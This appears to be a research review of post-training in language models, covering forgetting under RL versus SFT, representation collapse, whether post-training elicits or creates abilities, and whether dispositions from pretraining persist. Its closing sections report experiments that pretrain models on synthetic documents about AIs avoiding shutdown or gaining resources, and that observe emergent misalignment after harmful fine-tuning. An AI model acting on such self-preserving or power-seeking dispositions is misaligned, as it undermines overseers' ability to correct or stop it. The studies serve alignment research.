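In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open assistant, separately on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. The reinforcement learning reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. Because each method's result depends on its settings, they trained dozens of models and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six older benchmarks, including tests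 of general knowledge and programming.

When the model learned the new task through reinforcement learning, its scores on the older benchmarks hardly changed. With SFT, it performed about as well on the new task but lost a good deal of its old ability, most of all in maths. A similar comparison using a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can had the same outcome.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy training, in which a model learns from responses it has just generated. In a small experiment that shows why this might matter, they trained a simple network to recognize handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones. When the picture shows an even digit, any even digit counts as a correct answer, so many different outputs would get a perfect score.

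Suppose that for a picture of a 4 the network gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "8" 0.1, the other even digits 0.1 in total, and the odd digits 0.2. Reinforcement learning rewards all the even answers equally. In the ideal case it removes the odd answers and scales up the even ones in proportion, so "4" rises to 0.75. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. SFT with the label "8" would also make every answer correct, but it would put all the probability on "8", and the divergence would be ln(1/0.1), or 2.3.

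In this experiment, the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks, measured on the digit task alone, explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The same measure explained 71 per cent in the language models. Two further results suggest that the outputs matter more than the training method:

- SFT on labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible forgot even less than reinforcement learning.
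- SFT on the outputs of a network that had already gone through reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning.

Penalizing wrong answers did not explain why reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT. On the chemistry task, a version trained only on the model's own correct responses forgot about as little as the full method. A version trained on both good and bad responses from outside sources behaved like SFT.

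Changes in weights and activations were much poorer predictors. In the digit experiment, measures of weight change explained 34 to 58 per cent of the variation in forgetting, and distances between activations explained 52 to 55 per cent. This is a problem for any argument that infers what a model has kept from how far its representations have moved. Rofin and colleagues found that rotation and forgetting rose together, but they varied only the learning rate and starting checkpoint within one method. Shenfeld and colleagues compared different methods and used plain distances, which can be large even when the arrangement of the points is unchanged.

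The 96 per cent figure may also overstate how reliable the KL rule is. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) confirms that reinforcement learning forgets less and that SFT on text from reinforcement learning reduces forgetting. But across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. The theory also has a gap, because the proof in *RL's Razor* concerns the divergence of the new model from the old, whereas the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence of the old from the new, which is large when a model stops giving answers it used to give.

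Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't yet explain why a larger shift on a new task disrupts old knowledge. Their benchmarks measure whether a model still answers correctly, so they can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model still has but no longer uses.

### Several stages in a row

Developers often post-train a model in several stages, and small amounts of damage to its representations could accumulate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, propose that repeated stages concentrate representations in fewer directions and make later learning harder. Their main sequence trains on general instructions, then maths, code and safety. A second sequence swaps maths and code, a third puts safety first, and a fourth goes from general instructions to long reasoning and then preference training. Most stages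 train low-rank adapters.

After each stage they ran the same 12,000 texts through the model. They measured effective rank as a fraction of the available dimensions, and anisotropy, the average cosine similarity between representations, which rises when the vectors point in similar directions. They also measured how far each stage's adapters reused the directions of earlier ones. Finally, they trained each checkpoint for a short, fixed time on a task it had not seen and recorded the score. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B were:

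| Stage | Effective rank | Anisotropy | CKA | Adapter overlap | Score on the unseen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 | – | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 69.4 |
| Maths | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 66.8 |
| Code | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 64.9 |
| Safety | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 60.7 |
| General refresh | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 65.2 |

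In the reported measurements, representations become more concentrated and later learning gets worse over this sequence. Liu and colleagues' data don't establish that concentration causes the poorer learning, which remains a hypothesis. Every measure gets worse with each stage, so the total amount of training would predict the final column just as well. They describe a regression meant to control for the amount of training, but give no coefficients or confidence intervals in the text. The refresh, a short return to general instructions, improved both the geometry and the later score. This is the closest result in the table to a causal test, but more general training could help with a new task directly, even if it didn't change the effective rank.

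The paper argues on theoretical grounds that a task is harder to learn if it depends on a direction with little variance. Under simple assumptions, the number of examples needed grows as 1/variance, so if a direction keeps a quarter of its variance, learning the task takes four times as many examples. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't identify such a direction for any of its tasks.

The paper also claims that performance on the target tasks rose at every stage, but the score fell from 67.5 after maths to 66.9 after code. Safety training seems to do the most damage, but it also comes last in the main sequence, and the tables give no separate results for the sequence that puts it first. Parts of the paper read like a plan for a study, so its results need replication before anyone relies on them.

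Post-training doesn't always cause concentration, either. Tülu's effective rank rose during SFT and DPO, and Laubrock's CKA scores for three open models were well above the 0.72 in this table. The studies used different texts and layers, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

### Is post-training still small and narrow?

Some developers have recently reported using a lot of computation for post-training, whereas the case for persistence often assumes that it uses little. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large Chinese open model, puts the reinforcement learning budget at more than 10 per cent of the cost of pretraining, which is close to the share for the extended Olmo 3 run.

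Companies that build on another developer's base model can use much more computation for post-training. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model. Post-training then took more computation than the base model's pretraining. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85 per cent of the computation went into "additional training and RL". If the remaining 15 per cent was the base model's pretraining, later training used nearly six times as much. But "additional training" may include more next-token prediction, so the 85 per cent isn't a share for reinforcement learning alone.

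Research on how best to divide a compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning's share will grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning should get a larger share as total computation grows. In the simplified model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning rises at first and then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest share.

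Compute is a rather poor measure of how far the weights move. A reinforcement learning run spends much of its compute on generating responses, so a run that uses as much compute as pretraining doesn't necessarily change the model as much. Still, post-training is no longer always small, so arguments that assume it is now apply only to some models.

Breadth is harder to measure. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in environments, which are simulated settings with a task and a way to score it. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how data companies build copies of programs such as PowerPoint, with grading rules from experts, and sell them to AI developers along with environments for law, finance and biology. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the leading companies' strategy as training on millions of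 tasks across thousands of diverse environments, though this is his account rather than a company's figure. Scale AI, a data supplier, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that over half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from under a quarter six months earlier, but this figure doesn't measure the share of computation.

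Post-training can use many environments that have little variety. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Cursor on running hundreds of thousands of environments at once, all for coding. On a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Cursor's Federico Cassano compared a model's weights to a storage drive with limited space and said, "We care about only one task." A company with that aim has little reason to protect a model's other abilities and might even welcome some forgetting.

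Training on a broader range of tasks can change more of a pretrained model, because it produces gradients in more directions. But it also penalizes damage to more abilities. A model trained on law, spreadsheets and programming together can't improve its overall reward by ruining one of these abilities for a slight gain in another. Representations that many tasks share should therefore survive broad training better than narrow training. Representations that no training environment uses are most at risk, and developers are unlikely to notice if they are lost.

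### Replay and the length of training

Developers can use replay to protect abilities that the new data don't cover. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), small models learn reasoning problems of increasing length, and midtraining reserves 20 per cent of its budget for problems of the lengths seen in pretraining, to avoid forgetting. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes reinforcement learning updates that can also include midtraining data. Liu and colleagues propose replaying 5, 10 or 20 per cent of general or earlier data at each stage, but warn that this can weaken learning of the new task. Minder, Slocum and colleagues found this weakening when they mixed web text into narrow fine-tuning.

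Replay protects a model's outputs only on the kinds of data it covers. In the two-weight example, replay moved the weights to (3, −1), which preserved the answer for (1, 1) but changed the output for a third input, (0, 1), from 1 to −1. Training without replay would have left that output unchanged. A sample of pretraining data should protect more because it is varied, but a small sample will miss rare facts and unusual kinds of text.

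The damage also depends on the number of updates. In the runs by Rofin and colleagues, representations turned fastest at the start of fine-tuning, then kept turning, but more slowly. Liu and colleagues report that concentration kept growing with more training after gains on the target task had begun to level off. Ending training once performance on the new task stops improving should therefore prevent some needless damage.

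These findings suggest that SFT is the riskiest post-training stage in the Olmo 3 recipe, because it trains on responses written by other models and uses the highest learning rate and the most text. Laubrock's results on textbook summaries for the earlier OLMo 2 are consistent with this.

The effect of very long reinforcement learning runs is less certain, since many small updates can add up. Shenfeld and colleagues trained models of 3 and 7 billion weights on one new task at a time, so their results don't show whether reinforcement learning still does little damage in a run that uses more compute than pretraining did.

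## Whether post-training adds capabilities or draws out existing ones

If post-training mostly reuses what pretraining built, it should make existing abilities more reliable, which researchers call elicitation, and seldom create new ones. Most tests of this idea measure only behaviour. Researchers check how few examples a model needs to become an assistant, or whether it could already solve the same problems before post-training, given enough attempts.

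### A thousand examples

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested their superficial alignment hypothesis on a LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights. They collected 750 examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote or adapted another 250 in the tone of a helpful assistant. They fine-tuned the model on these 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning.

Crowd workers then compared the new model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's on 43 per cent of the prompts, and as that of Google's Bard on 58 per cent. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. LIMA could hold a conversation of several turns although its training data contained none, and adding 30 such dialogues greatly improved this ability.

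A base model evidently needs little data to become a passable assistant. But the comparison by Zhou and colleagues measured which answers people preferred, on requests such as trip plans and parenting advice, so it gave little information about reasoning. The test prompts also resembled the training data. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 of them closely, and 43 had a training example in a similar format.

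Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with right and wrong answers instead. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of maths, programming, instruction following or questions that combine two facts. Accuracy P kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. This can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy stops at 100 per cent.

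They also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples of school maths. The LIMA version solved 14.7 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and the maths version solved 46.5 per cent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4 per cent of the time and the maths version's 0.24 per cent. It evidently favoured a chatty style even when the answer was wrong. Human judges might have noticed more of the errors, but the result shows that preferences can be a poor guide to ability.

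Raghavendra and colleagues found that about 100 fine-tuning examples were enough to remove most formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data. They conclude that models don't learn all their capabilities in pretraining, though they allow that fine-tuning may only teach a model to apply its reasoning better. Base models that started out better stayed better at every amount of fine-tuning data. It remains unclear whether fine-tuning added to the models' representations, since fewer reasoning errors could come from new features or from better use of existing ones.

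They also tested whether a model can learn facts from after its pretraining, using 100 news events. They report that a Llama-3 8B model already fine-tuned to combine facts was better than the base model at learning and using the new ones. But the fine-tuned model was ahead before either had seen the news, scoring 32 per cent against 8 on direct questions, so part of its advantage must have come from something other than learning the new facts. In any case, learning a new fact doesn't require new representational geometry. For example, one of the events was that Miley Cyrus had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. A model that already represents the singer and the company only has to connect them.

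### The shortest program that adapts a model

Part of the disagreement came from the vagueness of words such as "knowledge" and "superficial". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (February 2026) replaces them with a quantity called task complexity:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model's weights θ

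The hypothesis then becomes that many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the shortest length, but any working program gives an upper limit. The researchers tried programs that contained a prompt, a small adapter, or training examples for fine-tuning the model before using it. They compressed prompts and examples with the model's predictions, so text the model predicts well takes few bits. They didn't count standard Python libraries toward program length.

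The models were checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before midtraining. With a minimal prompt, they solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of GSM8K. Some of the results were:

| Model and task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, English to French | none | 22.63 BLEU |
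| Olmo 3 7B, English to French | 3,992 bits | 34.43 BLEU |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference. In the GSM8K rows, a half-kilobyte program achieved most of the score, and one about 275 times as long added six points. Zhou and colleagues' result with a small dataset is therefore compatible with the steady gains Raghavendra and colleagues reported, because the two results concern different target scores.

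Some scores required far longer programs. The pretrained SmolLM3, which has three billion weights, reached its best GSM8K score (58.4 per cent) only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per weight. After post-training, the model reached 82.8 per cent, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits added very little. The paper interprets this as post-training making pretrained abilities easier to access. However, the post-training data for these models included the GSM8K training set, which may explain part of the effect.

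The definition is more useful for clarifying what "superficial" should mean than for determining whether post-training creates abilities, because it limits a program's length but not its running time. A few lines of code could generate arithmetic problems, check the model's answers and run reinforcement learning on them for a month. The program would be short no matter how much the model learned.

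The kind of program matters more for representations than its length. The best programs at the shortest lengths were prompts, which leave every weight unchanged, so their gains must come from computation the pretrained network can already do. The longest useful programs carried adapters, which change that computation. The paper also tested Chen and colleagues' proposal to count as superficial only what a model can do after retraining its output layer. On GSM8K this method gave neither short programs nor high scores, so the useful changes for maths seem to lie deeper in the network than the output layer.

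### Pass@k and the base model's rare successes

Another approach is to check whether the model could already solve a problem occasionally. If it solves the problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers draw n attempts, count the successes and calculate how often a random group of k attempts would include at least one success. With 10 attempts, 2 successes and k = 3, there are 120 possible groups and 56 contain no success, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

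Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves one on 30 per cent of attempts and the other on 5 per cent. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero:

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The trained model is much better with one attempt but much worse with 64. Yue and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in real models. Qu (2026) recounts in *Primitives and Paths* that models trained with reinforcement learning did substantially better than their base models with one attempt (pass@1), but the base models often caught up with many attempts. Yue and colleagues also checked the reasoning in a sample of the base models' successful answers. They concluded that reinforcement learning mainly raises the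 probability of solutions the base model can already find. The Tülu model's fall in pass@256 fits this conclusion.

When k is large, a model can pass the test by guessing. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 23 per cent chance of at least one hit in 256 attempts. The test can also miss a real but low success rate when k is small. After 128 failures in a row, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

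Li and Liu (2026) also raise a problem of principle in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. A language model gives nearly every text some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts a base model would solve almost everything, and no training could count as adding an ability. Comparing base and post-trained models therefore makes sense only with a stated limit on attempts.

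The outcome may also depend on the training recipe. Qu cites work by Bansal and colleagues (2026) in which SFT followed by reinforcement learning concentrated the model's answers, whereas reinforcement learning applied directly to pretraining checkpoints could improve pass@k at high k too. If that holds generally, reinforcement learning may not inherently cause the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed.

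### Agents that search

Yue and colleagues studied problems that a model answers without outside help. An agent that can search for information has more room to improve, because what it finds in one step can change what it does next. In *KARL* (2026), researchers at the software company Databricks trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open model that could already work as a search agent. One version learned to answer biomedical questions by searching a large collection of abstracts and writing a report. Each question has about seven expected facts, and a report's score depends on how many of them it contains.

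Three rounds of reinforcement learning raised the average score from 66.0 to 85.0. The trained model's single attempt matched the original model's best of eight attempts, and its best of two scored higher than the original's best of sixteen. The paper describes this as solving in two attempts problems that the original model "cannot solve in sixteen". The scores don't establish that, because they are averages of partial credit and would also rise if each report contained one or two more of the expected facts. Sixteen attempts is also far fewer than the hundreds at which base models tend to catch up.

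A second version learned to identify a person or thing from several clues spread across web documents. The researchers had the model attempt each question 16 times, both before and after a round of training, and marked each answer right or wrong. Of the questions that GLM 4.5 Air had never solved, the trained model solved 37.2 per cent at least once, although none of them were used in training. It also still solved, at least once, every question that the original model had always solved.

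Some of those gains may be due to chance. If the original model solves a question on 2 per cent of attempts, it will fail all 16 attempts about 72 per cent of the time. Given another 16 attempts, the unchanged model would have about a 28 per cent chance of solving the question at least once. Rerunning GLM 4.5 Air on the unsolved questions would show how much of the 37.2 per cent reflects learning.

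*KARL* also contains evidence about what the model learned. Long searches overflow the agent's context, so it has to summarize its progress from time to time. The researchers let one model search and the other write the summaries:

| Model that searches | Summaries by GLM 4.5 Air | Summaries by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Trained model | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Most of the gain came from better summaries. GLM 4.5 Air could already summarize text, so training probably taught it which details to keep for the task. Learning this could greatly extend what the agent can do without requiring many new features in the network.

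Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, designed a measure for agents called PASS@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in k attempts when each attempt allows up to T rounds of interaction with the environment. T matters for a question such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" An agent limited to one search per attempt can find the director's name but can't then look up the director's nationality, however many attempts it gets.

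They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an assistant with seven billion weights, on 200 questions that each required two searches. One version learned through reinforcement learning and the other through SFT on expert solutions to the same questions. They then made 64 attempts at each of 300 test problems, with up to five rounds of searching where the model had the tool. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once:

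| 100 problems of each kind | Original model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, without searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved five problems that the original did not, and failed one that the original solved. It did slightly worse than the original with a single attempt (0.335 against 0.363), but overtook it with more attempts, by a widening margin. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude from their result that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

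The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. If training made no difference, so that each changed problem was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22 per cent of the time. SFT on search questions also appeared to add five maths problems to those the model could solve, which suggests how much the counts vary by chance. The evidence for a difference between the two training methods is stronger. On dependent searches, the reinforcement learning version solved nine problems that the SFT version never did, and the reverse happened only once.

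Zhai and colleagues' own explanation fits poorly with the claim that reinforcement learning expanded the model's capabilities. SFT cut the average number of different search sequences per question from 40.1 to 14.7, while reinforcement learning raised it slightly, to 45.5. Neither the original model nor the reinforcement learning version gained much from more than two rounds of searching. Zhai and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning shifted probability towards strategies the original model already used, without adding many new ones. Their formal definition of expansion requires a problem that the original model could never solve in any number of attempts, which 64 failed attempts can't establish.

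### Putting known steps together

Reinforcement learning might also create an ability by combining skills the model already has. Qu describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which models first learned individual functions, such as f and g, without any examples that combined them. The models then learned to compute f(g(x)) through reinforcement learning, and this ability transferred to new settings.

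Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, offer a simple explanation of how such abilities could appear suddenly. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.3, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If the probability for each step rises to 0.7, the probability of solving the whole problem rises to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. A moderate improvement on each step therefore makes the model about 70 times more likely to solve the whole problem.

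One experiment used four artificial systems of algebra. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families trained on 12,800 single-step problems for 100 reinforcement learning updates, then attempted 800 problems with two to five steps. Before training, the models had failed many of these on all 128 attempts. After training, the success rate rose to at least one in eight in 22.6 per cent of those cases, and averaged about 60 per cent among the cases that improved this much. The chance of getting every step right, measured separately, also predicted success on whole problems, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96.

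Wang and colleagues regard solving the longer problems as a new capability, but it might not be one by the standard of Yue and colleagues. A model with a success rate of 0.0024 will usually fail 128 times in a row, but it has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in about 1,230 attempts. For longer tasks, the dispute has little practical importance. If a task has 20 steps and the model succeeds at each one half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95 per cent per step, the model completes the task in more than a third of attempts. Users would see a new ability, even though training had only amplified existing skills.

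The experiment also suggests that the models could already carry a result from one step to the next but lacked accuracy within a step, since they practised only single steps and then solved longer chains. Rewards on the single-step problems began near zero and rose sharply, so training may also have taught them the notation or the required answer format. But training made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single-step problems they had previously mastered.

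### Whether training can reach a success

Li and Liu try to reconcile the two sides by shifting attention from the training method to what the model can reach within a realistic budget. They describe four situations:

| Before training | What post-training can do |
|---|---|
| The model often behaves as desired | Make the behaviour more consistent |
| The desired behaviour is rare but appears among many samples | Select the rare successes and make them common |
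| Success requires a series of unlikely steps | Find a solution with the help of search, tools or checks on each step |
| The model never succeeds and no data show how | Nothing, until developers add new information or change the learning process |

They call the first two elicitation. Creation begins in the third, where search can find solutions that repeated sampling almost never would. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each right one time in ten. It will write the whole proof correctly about once in ten billion attempts. If a program checks each step and lets the model retry the ones it gets wrong, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in all. Developers can then use the finished proof as an SFT example or reward it in reinforcement learning.

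Without such help, training that rewards only complete solutions can hardly raise the probability of a response the model almost never samples, as described earlier. Li and Liu's paper is theoretical and has no experiments, but Qu tested a closely related idea. Qu proposed measuring, before reinforcement learning, how often the model produces a complete solution and how well it performs each component skill separately. A model that has the skills but produces no complete solutions should be failing to combine them, while a model that lacks the skills should need to acquire them first.

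The test used two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Qu first gave three small models different amounts of supervised training on these operations. Each then had 150 updates of reinforcement learning on sequences of two to four operations, with a reward only if every step was correct. The table shows pass@1 on new sequences before and after reinforcement learning, averaged over three runs:

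| Supervised training beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.003 → 0.172 | 0.001 → 0.234 | 0.005 → 0.399 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.476 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 0.064 → 0.452 | 0.548 → 0.979 | 0.046 → 0.311 |
| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.751 → 0.988 | 0.960 → 0.989 | 0.192 → 0.868 |

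Mastering the component skills did not reliably predict whether reinforcement learning would help. After separate training on F and G, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but the two Qwen models learned nothing from reinforcement learning. Gemma improved, and Qu later found that it had solved six of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. It apparently improved because reinforcement learning could reward those rare successes. Training on 100 examples of mixed sequences was enough for the two Qwen models to produce some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then made such solutions more common.

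This result complicates the finding of Yuan and colleagues, because reinforcement learning can compose known skills only if the model occasionally composes them by luck. It also differs from the algebra experiment, where the models could chain steps but performed the steps unreliably. Qu acknowledges that the component measurements haven't yet been shown to predict anything beyond what the rate of complete solutions predicts. The models are also very small, and the task is an artificial one whose component skills are known.

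The models trained on F and 300 mixed sequences performed G correctly in some sequences, but almost never when Qu asked for G by itself. The skill was apparently tied to its context, much as Park's models could use some new cities only for the task that had introduced them. A network that fails a test of a separate skill may therefore still contain the computation for it.

### New abilities from old features

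Combining existing skills in a new way gives a model a new ability, but may not require new representations. Suppose a model can name a film's director and a person's nationality, but rarely does one after the other when asked for the nationality of a film's director. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write the director's name first, which then becomes input for the next step. Each fact can come from the same layers and directions as before, and the main change is that the model is more likely to write the name. A probe for nationality trained on the original model should still work.

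To give the nationality of a film's director immediately, in one word, a model would have to find the director in its earlier layers and the nationality in later ones. If pretraining had stored both kinds of fact in the same layers, post-training might have to move one of them or build a second copy, which would change the representations considerably. Models trained with RLVR can often avoid this change because they usually write out their steps. A model that writes out its steps and one that answers immediately could therefore improve by the same amount on a test, even though only the second had its representations changed this way.

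Post-training can draw out an existing capability and still change the model's representations. OLMo 2's base model already held the information it needed to answer correctly about negated statements, but SFT improved its answers largely by changing how it represented those statements.

None of the behavioural tests can distinguish these cases, because they count correct answers and don't measure activations. A measurement by Zhai and colleagues comes closest. They ran the original Qwen model over 200 successful solutions written by the version trained with reinforcement learning. Its perplexity was 2.07 on the search queries and 3.08 on the reasoning, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two or three equally likely tokens. The original model could therefore predict the trained model's text fairly well, which makes extensive rewiring less likely. But perplexity depends only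 on token probabilities, and two networks can give similar probabilities while representing the text differently.

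## Whether dispositions learned in pretraining survive post-training

A model may learn dispositions as well as abilities from its pretraining text. Dispositions are behavioural tendencies, such as accepting or evading shutdown. To test whether they survive post-training, researchers pretrain versions of a model on different text, give every version the same post-training and measure which differences in behaviour remain. This is expensive, so most of these experiments use small models or vary only the last part of pretraining.

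In 2023, Korbak and colleagues tried to shape models' conduct during pretraining by using human preferences. They used control sequences to mark how well the text fitted those preferences, so that a model could learn from unwanted text while also learning that it was unwanted. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) cites this work along with later attempts to remove, rewrite or tag harmful documents, or to add documents about well-behaved AIs.

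### Adding documents about AI behaviour

Tice and colleagues suspected that a model acting as an AI assistant behaves as its training text has led it to expect AIs to behave. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The four main versions differed only in what they read about AI:

- The unfiltered version read ordinary text.
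- For the filtered version, a keyword filter removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining text, including most discussion of AI.
- The misalignment version read ordinary text plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents in which AIs take misaligned actions.
- The alignment version read ordinary text plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents in which AIs consider such actions and choose the aligned one.

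The misalignment evaluation used 4,174 scenarios, each offering two actions. The misaligned action would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Of the scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and the synthetic documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect generalized.

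Aligned documents cut the base model's misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent on the article questions and from 40 to 6 per cent on the textbook questions. All versions then went through SFT on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO. The team also trained versions that received the documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the article questions:

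| Added documents | When added | Base model | After SFT and DPO | After SFT and DPO, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| None, most AI text removed | – | 30.9 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Misaligned AIs | Throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned AIs | Midtraining | 67.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Misaligned AIs | Final billion tokens | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 |
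| Aligned AIs | Throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Aligned AIs | Midtraining | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Aligned AIs | Final billion tokens | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

Post-training shrank most of the differences but did not remove them. Adding aligned documents throughout put the base model 35.5 points below the unfiltered one, a gap that fell to 21.7 points after SFT and DPO. When the documents were added only in midtraining, the gap fell from 38.7 points to 10.7. The effect may have lasted better in the first case because exposure began earlier or because those models were trained on about ten times as many of the documents.

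After post-training, models trained on the misaligned documents late were still more misaligned than the unfiltered model, but the model trained on them throughout was less misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, post-training can reverse a difference in disposition from pretraining rather than only dilute it, as it did here.

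Several facts limit what this persistence shows. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI itself, so they put little direct pressure on the dispositions that the scenarios measure. The finished Olmo 3 7B, which had no such documents added, chose the misaligned action only 15.2 per cent of the time, so a different training recipe can reach a similar result. Each condition also had only one training run. On personality questionnaires, which covered traits such as narcissism, post-training removed most of the differences between versions.

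### Whether models drift back

If post-training only covers up a disposition, further training on something unrelated might uncover it. Ji and colleagues (2025) predict this from a theory that treats training as data compression. As *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarizes it, further fine-tuning disturbs what a model learned from a dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. Olmo 3 7B Think had about 130 times as many pretraining tokens as SFT tokens. Taken literally, the rule implies that a little further training would disturb what the model learned in SFT about 130 times as much as what it learned in pretraining, so the model would drift back towards its pretraining behaviour.

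An early draft by Tice and colleagues seemed to confirm that dispositions learned in pretraining can survive post-training. After training on about 120 million more tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, the unfiltered and misalignment versions returned to their base models' rates of misalignment. The effect disappeared when the team repeated the test with more data and a slightly different mixture, and they added a note that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

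In the revised experiment, the models were fine-tuned on 728 million tokens and generally stayed at the level they had reached at the end of post-training. This is evidence against a strong general tendency to revert, at least under harmless fine-tuning at this scale. But the aligned documents did not protect the models from harmful fine-tuning. All four main versions developed emergent misalignment after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

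### A test on a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes testing the same kind of documents on a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After standard pretraining, one version was trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about aligned AIs, a second was trained on the same number about misaligned AIs, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same SFT and RLVR on maths, code and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect. The finished models were about equally capable.

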